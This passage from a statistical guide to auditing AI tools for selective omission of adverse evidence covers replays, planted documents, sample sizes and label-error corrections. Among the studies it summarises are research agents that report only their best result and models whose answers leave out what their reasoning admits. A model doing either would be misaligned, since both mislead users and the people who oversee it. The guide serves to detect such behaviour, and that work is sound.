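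Many systems shorten documents to fit a length limit before the model reads them, which can remove evidence without changing the answer's conclusion. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, deleted a sentence of supporting evidence from a text and, separately, a sentence of the same length that was not evidence. In their development data, the model's answer stayed the same both times in 63% to 78% of cases. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that shortening was harmless just because the answer stayed the same.

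Lei and Liu's detector compares the probabilities that a model gives to every possible next word before and after a deletion. When given two deletions that both left the answer unchanged, the detector in 82.7% of cases picked the one that had removed evidence, compared with 50% for guessing. It needs all of the model's next-word probabilities, so it suits developers and researchers with open models better than outside auditors.

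Retrieval failure is probably the first cause to check, judging by a large audit of AI answers about the news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600, and three AI models sorted the errors by cause. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a source on the same subject that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source. In 8.2%, the chatbot overrode what it had retrieved with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, which is the category closest to discarding evidence.

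Language caused some of the substitutions. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other languages, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia for Hindi questions more often than any Hindi news outlet. *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' summary, describes a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry website that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have increased the chatbots' use of English sources.

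These figures describe wrong answers to factual questions, not missing evidence on contested ones, and the causes of omission may differ. The three models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them. Suzgun and colleagues also point out that the chatbot's model helps write the search queries and choose the sources, so their categories do not cleanly separate the search system from the model. A tool that searches for "benefits of" a drug and never for its harms will fail to retrieve adverse studies, and that failure favors one side. Where the interface shows the queries, the auditor should read them.

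### What search logs can and cannot show

A search log can show whether a missing document reached the system. The figures Strauss and colleagues collected in spring 2025 differ widely between model families.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median pages visited but not cited | 0 | 4 | 5 |
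| Answers with no recorded visit | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

GPT-4o appears to have the best record, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that its logs are trimmed. If so, a company can close the gap by logging less, while one that keeps a full log looks worse. A page's presence in a log is good evidence that the system retrieved it, but its absence is only weak evidence that the system did not.

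Strauss and colleagues recommend a standard log that identifies every page the system retrieved and can include the relevance score the system gave it. An auditor could then check whether the system cited adverse pages less often than favourable pages with the same score. The scores would also need an audit, since a system that scored adverse pages too low would pass this test.

Research on AI agents that run experiments and write scientific papers suggests how much a fuller log might help. These agents can try several methods and report only the best result. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked a separate AI model to detect this flaw in a set of projects, half of which had it. The model was right 53.5% of the time when given only the finished paper, barely better than guessing, and 70.0% when also given the logs and code. With the logs and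 code, it caught 67% of the flawed projects, up from 32%, but also wrongly flagged 27% of the sound ones.

Across four kinds of flaw, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 74.0%. When a flaw seldom occurred naturally, Luo and colleagues inserted it by hand and edited the logs to match, so the auditing model always had a trace to find. They acknowledge that their methods may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs.

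### Comparing the visible reasoning with the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor who can read that reasoning may find an adverse study that the answer omits. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often the reasoning and the answer differ. He gave 12 open models test questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's support for a wrong answer, and examined the 10,506 cases in which the model chose the answer the hint suggested.

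| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied by hint, with 38.7% for a professor's opinion and 62.7% for supposedly leaked or unauthorized information. Models might have learned to leave out whatever would look bad in an answer. Young suggests this is a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer, not deliberate deception.

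Young detected mentions by searching for words such as "professor", "source" and "pattern". The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain one of these words by accident, and the true difference may be smaller. The 11.8% is a warning for auditors because in those cases the hint apparently influenced the answer, but a keyword search found no mention of it in either the reasoning or the answer.

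Qiu and colleagues found topics that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in its reasoning but not in its answer. To estimate what the answer would otherwise have contained, they gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 was built, and compared the two answers. On broad social topics, R1 used the word "government" less often than V3 on 77 topics and more often on 29. On topics about specific events, it used "oversight" less often on 18 and more often on five.

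This pattern fits suppression, but it could also arise if V3 responded to the reasoning as if it were an essay to assess. That would explain why the words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "dimension" and "objective". To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to change only the suspected step, which is difficult when the replay uses a different model.

### Replaying an answer with one thing changed

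In a replay, the auditor changes one thing and regenerates the AI's answer from a frozen record of its search. If the answers differ more than they do in replays without the change, the change caused the difference.

Luo and colleagues used this logic to test their research agents. They gave one agent, The AI Scientist v2, five experiments ranked by training performance, and it chose the top-ranked one in 82.0% of trials. They then reversed the final test scores, so that the experiment with the best training results had the worst test score. The agent now chose that experiment in only 31.5% of trials and the one with the poorest training results in 49.0%, up from zero. Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift.

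In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) applied replays to citations. They built a search agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had it answer 129 everyday questions, and saved every message and search result. They then looked for pairs of documents from the same search that supported the same fact, so the agent could reasonably have cited either. They chose 113 pairs without looking at the documents' ranks or whether the agent had cited them. A human reviewer later confirmed that in 103 of the pairs, both documents supported the same fact. Some questions concerned the same subject, so the analysis groups the pairs into 89 independent families.

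For each pair, the researchers picked one document as the target and generated four new answers. They placed the target above or below its competitor and wrote it as continuous prose or with headings and lists. Software checked that the rest of the record was identical each time.

In the original answers, the agent cited 85.1% of the documents that appeared first in a list of search results and 42.8% of those that appeared fifth. This gap of 42.3 percentage points may overstate the effect of position, because search engines try to put the best pages first, and those pages may earn more citations on merit. When Selvam and Ghosh moved the target above its competitor, its chance of being cited rose by 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9), but this result was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In a further check on 56 pairs held out from the main experiment,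 the estimated effect was zero (interval −5.4 to 5.4).

Selvam and Ghosh caution against subtracting one figure from the other to calculate how much of the gap is due to quality. The figures come from different sets of documents, and the average swap moved a document by only about two places, whereas the 42.3-point gap is between first place and fifth. The safer lesson for an audit of omission is that a large observed gap can shrink or vanish under controlled conditions, as could happen to a gap between favourable and adverse sources.

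Format had a clearer effect, but only on how many times the agent cited a document. When the target document had headings and lists, the agent cited it about 0.5 more times per answer, from a base of 2.7. The chance that the agent cited it at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the interval (−1.4 to 10.4) includes zero. An auditor should therefore record both whether an answer cites an adverse source and how often. If adverse findings mostly appear in reports without headings or lists, format alone could make them less prominent in answers without removing them.

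The researchers also regenerated 120 answers without changing anything. In 15% of them, the target switched between being cited and not being cited, so a single replay of one answer is weak evidence. They estimate that this randomness accounts for 45% of the variation in the effects they measured from single answers.

An outside auditor could build a similar agent on a developer interface, but it might behave differently from a finished product built on the same model. The company that runs a product such as ChatGPT holds the full search records, so only the company, or a regulator with the power to demand its help, could replay a consumer's actual answer.

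### Swapping only the side

The two documents in each CITECHOICE pair supported the same fact, so the experiment did not test whether the side a document supports affects its citation. In an untried variant that would test this, the auditor would take one document from a frozen record and write two versions that differ only in the finding. For example, a trial of 400 patients finds that the drug beat placebo in one version and that it did not in the other. The publisher, date, length, layout and position stay the same, which rules out most of the innocent causes. The auditor never publishes either version, so no patient can come across the false one.

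Suppose the auditor does this for all 200 questions in the invented data. The tool cites the favourable version in 120 answers and the adverse version in 90. It cites both versions or neither for 130 questions, only the favourable one for 50, and only the adverse one for 20. Random variation would flip decisions in each direction about equally often. A split of 50 to 20 is 3.6 standard deviations from an even one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

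The tool may still have had a reasonable basis for neglecting the adverse version. If most other documents in the record favour the drug, the adverse version is an outlier, and a careful reader might give it less weight. To test this, the auditor can reverse the finding of every document in the record and repeat the swap. A tool that follows the majority will now neglect the favourable version, while a tool biased towards favourable findings will still neglect the adverse one.

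Even a clear preference for good news would not establish intent, because the model could have learned it from training text that overrepresents positive findings, as the published antidepressant trials do.

### Testing whether a summary depends on a fact

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can also keep the answer fixed and change the sources. If the answer uses a source, hiding that source should make the answer less probable. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three models that answer questions about text, images, sound and video. For audio clips, hiding the parts that a model cited lowered the answer's probability less than hiding the parts that the OmniTrace method identified. An answer can therefore cite an adverse study that had little influence on it.

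Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a study from November 2026, applied a similar idea to single facts. Suppose a source states that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. The researchers change this to "nearly two thirds" and leave the summary alone. If the summary includes the original figure, it should now be less probable. If the summary omits the figure, its probability should barely move. The measure is

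change = L(summary | original source) − L(summary | altered source)

where L is the average log probability of each token, a word or part of a word, in the summary. A small change suggests that the summary omits the fact.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary included a chosen fact and the other left it out. They measured how often the method would rate a randomly chosen summary without the fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one with it, so guessing would score 0.5. With one altered source, the scores for four models ranged from 0.713 to 0.779, and averaging over several alterations raised them to between 0.764 and 0.825. Shuffling the alterations so that they no longer matched the chosen facts lowered the scores to about 0.54, so the method was responding to the chosen fact and not to just any change in the source.

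The signal also depended on wording. A summary that repeats the source's phrase "three quarters" can become less probable when the source is reworded to say "75%", even though the fact is the same. Karkehabadi and colleagues measured this effect by rewording each fact without changing its meaning, then subtracted it from the single-alteration results. The scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the original signal may therefore have come from shared phrases rather than shared meaning, although the comparison is slightly uneven because four of the 80 pairs had no usable rewording.

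This weakness matters for an audit of AI answers, which usually paraphrase their sources. An answer that fairly described a drug's risks in different words might appear to omit them. The auditor also has to choose the fact in advance, and someone who knows which fact to look for can often just read the answer to check for it. The method would be most useful for screening more answers than people could read, if researchers can make it less sensitive to wording.

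### Planting documents for the system to find

A planted document is a relevant document that the auditor places where the system will retrieve it, to see whether the system includes it in its answer. Unlike a replay, a planted document can test a finished product from outside. The auditor also knows the document exists, so does not have to estimate how much evidence the system could have found. Using planted documents to detect selective omission is still a proposal.

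The auditor should publish accurate summaries of real studies, because false medical claims on the open web could harm patients. For each treatment, the auditor chooses one favourable and one adverse study of similar size, date and quality, and writes a page about each with the same length and layout. They then randomly assign the two pages to two websites they control. Once search engines have had time to index the pages, the auditor asks the tool about each treatment several times and checks the websites' server logs to see which pages the tool opened.

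Suppose the auditor plants a pair of pages for each of the 200 treatments in the invented data, with these results.

| Stage (invented data) | Favourable pages | Adverse pages |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 200 | 200 |
| Returned by a search for the exact title | 180 | 180 |
| Opened by the tool | 150 | 147 |
| Cited in an answer | 90 | 45 |
| Finding described in an answer | 84 | 30 |

The tool opened almost as many adverse pages as favourable ones, so retrieval failure and paywalls cannot explain the difference. It cited 60% of the favourable pages it opened, but only 31% of the adverse ones. When it did cite an adverse page, it was also less likely to describe the finding. The tool therefore left out the adverse evidence after opening the pages. If it had opened 150 favourable pages and only 60 adverse ones, the auditor would suspect the search ranking or the queries instead.

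Two real studies always differ in more than their findings, so the auditor needs many pairs for the other differences to average out. The tool may also ignore new websites with no reputation, and if it opens neither page in a pair, the auditor can't tell from that pair whether it selects evidence by side. A company that recognized the planted pages could treat them differently. The auditor can reduce this risk by spreading the pages over many ordinary-looking sites and keeping the list private until the audit is over.

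If the product lets users upload files, the auditor can upload the planted documents instead. Nobody else would see them, so they could describe an imaginary drug, with pairs of reports identical except for the result. This comparison is cleaner, but it doesn't test the web search.

### Sampling what the system discarded

In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of files and hand over the relevant ones. To estimate how many relevant files the search missed, lawyers use an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded files, as the experts in Chang and Zhang's example did with rejected papers.

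Suppose a search of 100,000 files finds 9,100 relevant ones and discards 90,000. The lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded files and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. The search therefore missed about 900 relevant files (95% confidence interval roughly 500 to 1,500) and found about 91% of the total. The elusion rate alone doesn't show what share of the relevant files a search missed. If this search had found only 300 relevant files, the same 1% rate would mean that it had missed three quarters of them.

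An auditor with a complete log could do the same with the pages that an AI tool retrieved but did not cite, labelling each relevant page as adverse or favourable. Suppose the log for the invented data lists 2,800 such pages. The auditor reads 400 of them at random and finds 90 relevant adverse pages and 110 relevant favourable ones. Multiplying by seven gives an estimate of about 630 adverse and 770 favourable pages in the full 2,800. The tool cited 300 adverse pages and 900 favourable ones, so it cited about 32% of the relevant adverse pages it retrieved and about 54% of the favourable ones.

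This sample consists of documents the tool encountered in ordinary use, so it gives a better idea than planted pages do of how much real evidence readers are missing. But the pages differ in more than the side they support, and the auditor still has to rule out quality, format and position as causes of the omissions. The sample also excludes any page the tool never retrieved. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a party to preserve its discarded files and let the other side inspect a sample, but an outside auditor of an AI tool has only the log the company chooses to provide. The company may already have removed the most important pages from it.

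## Units, sample sizes and error rates

The invented data set has 1,200 citations from 200 answers, and citations in the same answer tend to resemble each other. An auditor who treats them as 1,200 independent observations will be too confident in the result. The auditor has to decide what counts as one observation before working out how many answers to collect.

### Matching the unit to the conclusion

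The unit of analysis is whatever the auditor treats as one independent observation. Each possible unit supports a different conclusion.

| Unit | Conclusion it can support | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | How the tool chose sources for these answers | Citations in one answer resemble each other |
| Claim | Whether the text reports adverse findings | One finding may count as several claims |
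| Answer | How often readers get a one-sided answer | Long answers have more chances to mention the other side |
| Question | How the tool handles questions of this kind | Repeated answers are not new questions |
| Topic | Whether the pattern extends across subjects | The audit may cover only a few topics |
| Interested party | Whether tools favour advertisers or developers in general | There may be only a handful of parties to study |

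A thousand answers about one drug are weak evidence of how a tool treats drugs in general. Suppose, in another invented example, that the adverse share of a tool's citations varies between treatments with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A thousand answers about one treatment would measure that treatment's share to within a point or two, but the result would typically differ from the average for all treatments by 15 points. An estimate from one answer about each of 200 treatments would typically differ from that average by about two points.

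In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is less certain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly on the questions asked but not on the wider population of questions. Similarly, claiming that a tool omitted adverse evidence about 200 particular treatments requires less evidence than claiming the same about medical treatments in general.

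Asking each question more than once lets a comparison of two models reliably detect smaller differences. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), asking 198 questions ten times each instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. On the same assumptions, no number of repeats would bring it below 6.6, because the choice of questions is also a source of error.

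Treating repeated measurements as independent is an error called pseudoreplication. An auditor can make this error by counting each citation marker as a separate observation. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, the median answer contained 29 citation markers but cited only six different documents, so counting every marker would give nearly five times as many observations with no new sources.

Conclusions about interested parties are the hardest to support. Ten thousand answers could show that a tool favours five particular advertisers, but five advertisers are too few to show that it favours advertisers in general. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard methods that allow for clustering. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% may have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

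An audit can use several units if it keeps them distinct. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026), a study of information lost when software translates requests between AI services, gives the unit and the denominator for each main result.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose the auditor knows that 30% of the relevant evidence is adverse and wants to detect a tool that cites only 25%. The number of independent citations needed is

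n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the expected share, 0.30, and p₁ is the share the auditor wants to detect, 0.25. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The result is about 640 citations.

Citations in the same answer are rarely independent, so the auditor multiplies this by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

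The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of citations per answer and ρ is the correlation between citations in the same answer. A correlation of 0 means citations in one answer are no more alike than citations in different answers, and 1 means all the citations in an answer are on the same side. With six citations per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3, or 2.5, and the audit needs about 1,600 citations, or 270 answers.

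Clustering can matter even more than this. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error of model scores, a design effect of about nine. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, the design effect was about 3.5. An auditor who translates every question into several languages should expect a similar loss of effective sample size.

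The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but a small pilot can estimate it. The audit would need about 160 answers if the correlation were 0.1 and about 370 if it were 0.5. Some of the correlation exists because certain treatments have more evidence against them than others. Comparing each answer with the pool for its own question removes that part, so the auditor should estimate the correlation from the differences that remain.

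In the original invented data, the shortfall of 60 adverse citations was 4.4 standard deviations when the calculation treated the answers as simple random selections. Dividing by the square root of 2.5 reduces it to 2.8. Chance would produce a shortfall that large in roughly one audit in 400, so the evidence is still fairly strong, though far weaker than it first appeared. The 200 answers were also slightly too few, since the sample-size formula gives an audit of that size about a two-in-three chance of detecting a five-point gap.

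When the auditor has to estimate the reference share from an equally large sample of sources in the pool, both samples contribute error. The audit then needs about 520 answers and the same number of six-source sets from the pool. The table shows how these requirements change with the gap when the reference share is 30% and the design effect is 2.5.

| Adverse share to detect | Gap | Answers needed if the reference is known | Sets of six needed on each side if it is estimated |
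|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2 points | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| 25% | 5 points | 270 | 520 |
| 20% | 10 points | 64 | 120 |
| 15% | 15 points | 27 | 50 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample size needed. The 27 answers in the last row are too few for the usual methods to be reliable, so an auditor should collect at least 50 even when looking for a large omission.

Pairing can reduce the amount of sampling needed to estimate the reference. If the auditor takes both samples from the same questions, and their adverse shares have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, each sample can be about half as large as it would be without pairing. In other designs, the smallest detectable effect may be larger than an auditor would like, such as the roughly 8.5 points in Selvam and Ghosh's main test of whether format affects citation.

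An auditor who considers a missed omission especially serious can choose a higher power. With a known reference, detecting the five-point gap takes about 350 answers at 90% power and 430 at 95%. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025), which tested how often models comply with misspelled, translated or role-play versions of a request, used 95% power.

### When some labels are wrong

An audit of 500 answers with 20 sources in each pool requires 10,000 labels, so the auditor will probably use an AI model to assign most of them. The model's errors can hide a real omission. For example, a model with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity mislabels 15% of adverse sources and 10% of favourable ones.

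If 30% of the pool is adverse, a model that labels 85% of adverse items and 10% of other items as adverse will label 32.5% of the pool as adverse (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.10). If 25% of the tool's citations are adverse, the model will label 28.75% of them as adverse. These labeling errors shrink the gap from 5 percentage points to 3.75. The smaller gap alone multiplies the required sample size by about 1.8, and the extra variation in the labels raises this to nearly 1.9.

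The audit therefore needs about 1,200 independent citations instead of 640. With a design effect of 2.5, that requires 500 answers. If the model's errors are independent, they weaken the correlation between citations in the same answer, and about 360 answers would be enough. But a model that misreads one study of a drug may also misread the next, so 500 is safer.

The auditor also has to label the citations and the pool in the same way. Comparing the model's 28.75% for the citations with a human-labelled 30% for the pool would leave a gap of only 1.25 points. Labelling errors can distort counts of one-sided answers even more. An answer with six favourable citations has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of receiving at least one false adverse label, which would make it look two-sided.

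#### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, recovers the true share from the labelled one:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When a model labels the sources, the share of citations it labels positive must be corrected for its errors, using its sensitivity and specificity. The auditor estimates both by comparing the model's labels with human labels on a sample of sources. If the model labels 28.75% of citations positive, and its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity 90%, the corrected share is (0.2875 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or 25%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to AI judges and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's estimated sensitivity and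 specificity.

The human-labelled sample has to be large. With 200 human labels, half on adverse sources and half on favourable ones, the corrected share in this example has a margin of error of more than six points, however many sources the model labels. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 2,000 human labels. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of label adds more uncertainty. In this example, the pilot would lead the auditor to check about five favourable sources for every two adverse ones.

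The unit matters for this correction too. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that check customer-service agents, warns against correcting a rate for individual conversation turns with a sensitivity measured for whole patterns of failure. Similarly, an auditor should not correct the share of one-sided answers with the model's sensitivity for single citations. The auditor also cannot easily use the results of Venkit and colleagues here, because they reported correlations between human and AI labels, not sensitivity and specificity.

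#### Combining human and model labels

In prediction-powered inference, a newer approach, the auditor takes the share of the full data that the model labels adverse and subtracts the amount by which the model overstates that share in a human-labelled sample. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels more or less weight depending on how closely they track the human ones.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The figures below apply their formulas to the invented example, with 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen citations and a very large number of model labels. The figures ignore clustering.

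| Method | Margin of error for the adverse share |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1 points |
| PPI++ | 1.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction barely improves on the human labels alone. However, Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the human-labelled sample has a different mix of adverse and favourable sources from the full data, provided the model's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the mixes differ. An auditor who chooses the sources for human checking at random avoids this problem and can use prediction-powered inference, which is more precise.

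Both methods can fail if the auditor measures the model's error rates on one group of sources and applies them to another. Suppose that 30% of both the cited and the uncited sources are adverse, but the model correctly labels 85% of the adverse cited sources and 95% of the adverse uncited ones. It will label 32.5% of the cited sources and 35.5% of the uncited sources as adverse. This false gap of 3 points is almost as large as the 3.75-point gap that a real omission would produce.

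Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that such differences can be severe when AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for the other's, where 1 means the judge is no better than guessing. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The auditor should therefore measure the labelling model's errors separately for cited and uncited sources.

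#### Is it worth using more than one judge?

Studies disagree about how much error the choice of judge adds. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared three AI judges on 141 answers from a safety test. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%. In his safety and political applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Collecting more answers does not fix this, because the differences between judges remain.

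Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, attributes only 2% to 16% of the variation to the judge and recommends more questions instead. But he measured whether one judge gave the same label twice, whereas Messing measured whether different judges agreed. Kaplan also compared models before and after a change, so a constant bias in the judge would cancel. It would also cancel when an auditor compares cited sources with a pool, if the judge treats both groups alike. An auditor who reports an adverse share on its own should use several judges, because the bias would remain in that figure.

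### How often an alarm is right

Even when a test's false-positive rate is only 5%, most of its alarms can be wrong if few systems omit evidence selectively. Suppose regulators audit 1,000 systems, 50 of which do. A test with 80% power catches 40 of the 50. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or about 48. Only 40 of the roughly 88 alarms, or about 46%, are right.

If 20% of systems omitted selectively, 80% of the alarms would be right. The auditor rarely knows this base rate, but can report how the share of correct alarms depends on it. Half of a two-sided test's 5% false-alarm rate comes from answers with too much adverse evidence, so counting only alarms about too little would raise the share of correct alarms from the earlier 46% to about 63%.

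Repeating the audit on new questions is more effective than either. Of the 40 systems the auditor correctly flagged, 32 would fail again, compared with two or three of the 48 false alarms. About 93% of the systems that failed twice would have a real omission. This assumes that the false alarms came from chance. If they came from a biased candidate pool or a bad classifier, the second audit would probably produce them again.

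### Testing many topics

An overall average can miss an omission confined to one subject, so an auditor will want to examine each topic separately. Kaplan saw a similar effect in a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, where two shifted clearly but the model's overall score did not change. But if an auditor tests 20 topics at the 5% level, an even-handed tool has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

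The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 topics, each topic's p-value must be no higher than 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Detecting a five-point gap at that level takes about 510 answers per topic, or more than 10,000 in all, even with perfect labels and a known reference.

Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead controls the expected share of flagged topics that are false alarms. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is no more than k × 0.05/20, then flags the k topics with the smallest p-values.

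Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm each flag one topic, and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four. Holm suits a public accusation about a particular topic, since it limits the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of topics for further investigation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg and applies them to every comparison, including those the analyst might prefer not to report.

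These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test. An auditor who reads the answers, notices that cancer drugs look bad and then tests only cancer drugs has in effect tested every topic. One solution is to use half of the questions to find suspicious topics and the other half to test them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes such a system, in which an AI model proposes differences between two models using one set of prompts and a statistical test checks them on another.

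### Registering the analysis in advance

The choice of labelling model and instructions can matter as much as the choice of topics. Messing cites research by Baumann and colleagues, who found that someone free to choose both the model and its instructions could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant results. To rule this out, the auditor can register the analysis before collecting any answers. The registration should fix the questions, the unit, the standard, the labelling instructions, the main test and the rule for excluding failed answers.

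Publishing the list of questions before the audit would let the company prepare for them. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list, and release the questions after the audit.

An auditor who registers hypotheses can still explore the data. Selvam and Ghosh declared one main hypothesis and 16 secondary ones in advance, and labelled other analyses as exploratory. Their finding that format affects the number of citations was secondary, and it remained significant after Holm's correction raised its p-value from 0.0022 to 0.033. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* goes further and labels each statistical criterion by whether the researchers set it in an internal record, before the relevant run or after seeing the results.

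### When the system changes during the audit

Companies update AI systems without notice, so an audit that lasts several weeks may combine answers from two versions. The auditor can check for this by asking the same control questions at the start, middle and end.

An audit for selective omission could follow Kaplan's method. He wrote 30 questions about each of two kinds of behaviour, with six paraphrases of each question, and treated the question as the unit because its paraphrases produce similar answers. To measure the noise floor, he compared two samples from the same version of a model, and did this for each version. On one set of questions, two of 40 such comparisons wrongly showed a difference, about what a 5% false-positive rate would produce.

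With 30 questions, Kaplan's test could detect changes as small as about 3 points in a model that nearly always answered the same way, but in more variable models the smallest detectable change was roughly 6 to 11 points. A result of "no change" should therefore be reported with the size of change the test could have missed.

Auditors with developer access can use a more direct check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities a model gives to possible first words of its reply on two occasions. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the two sets of results together and counts how often the shuffled sets differ more than the real ones. A significant difference suggests the model has changed, but not that it has begun to omit more evidence.

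#### Looking at the results early

Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they become significant increases the chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), an ordinary test repeated after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed.

Sequential tests allow repeated checking. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses one based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the tool is even-handed, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however often they check.

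To test whether fewer than 30% of citations are adverse, the auditor could start with £1 and bet on each citation, multiplying the total by 0.25/0.30 if the citation is adverse and by 0.75/0.70 if it is favourable. If the true share were 25%, the total would reach £20 after about 490 independent citations on average. Citations within a real answer are not independent, so the auditor should place one bet on each answer as a whole.

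A sequential test may also never reach a verdict. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested ways to detect a service that secretly answers some queries with a different model. A betting test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of a different size from the same family, and 68 to detect a distinct model. When only the randomness setting differed, the test almost never reached a verdict within the 200-query limit. Such a result is indeterminate and does not show that the service is clean.

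An auditor checking several topics can bet separately on each. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine the totals from these bets. Tracking the largest total, with a threshold raised to allow for the number of topics, works well if only a few topics are affected. Multiplying the totals is faster if many topics each show a small omission. The paper also proposes a combined test that performs well in both situations.

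The model that labels the sources can also change. To detect this, Li has the AI judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items at regular intervals. The items never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In all 60 runs, this method correctly attributed the effect of a new judge version to the judge rather than to the monitored system.

### A complete plan for the invented medical assistant

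Suppose the 200 invented answers were a pilot, and the auditor now wants to test the single claim that, when users ask neutral questions about medical treatments, the assistant cites less adverse evidence than an even-handed selection would. The auditor registers the following plan.

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Unit | The treatment, with one answer for each |
| Questions | 550 treatments, drawn at random from a public list, all in the same neutral wording |
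| Candidate pool | About 20 relevant sources per treatment, from three search tools and the assistant's own citations |
| Main standard | The adverse share of each treatment's pool |
| Second standard | The studies in a recent systematic review, where one exists |
| Labels | An AI model labels every source without knowing which ones the assistant cited; people check 1,000 cited and 1,000 uncited sources, chosen at random |
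| Main test | Observed minus expected adverse citations, added up across treatments, at the 5% level |
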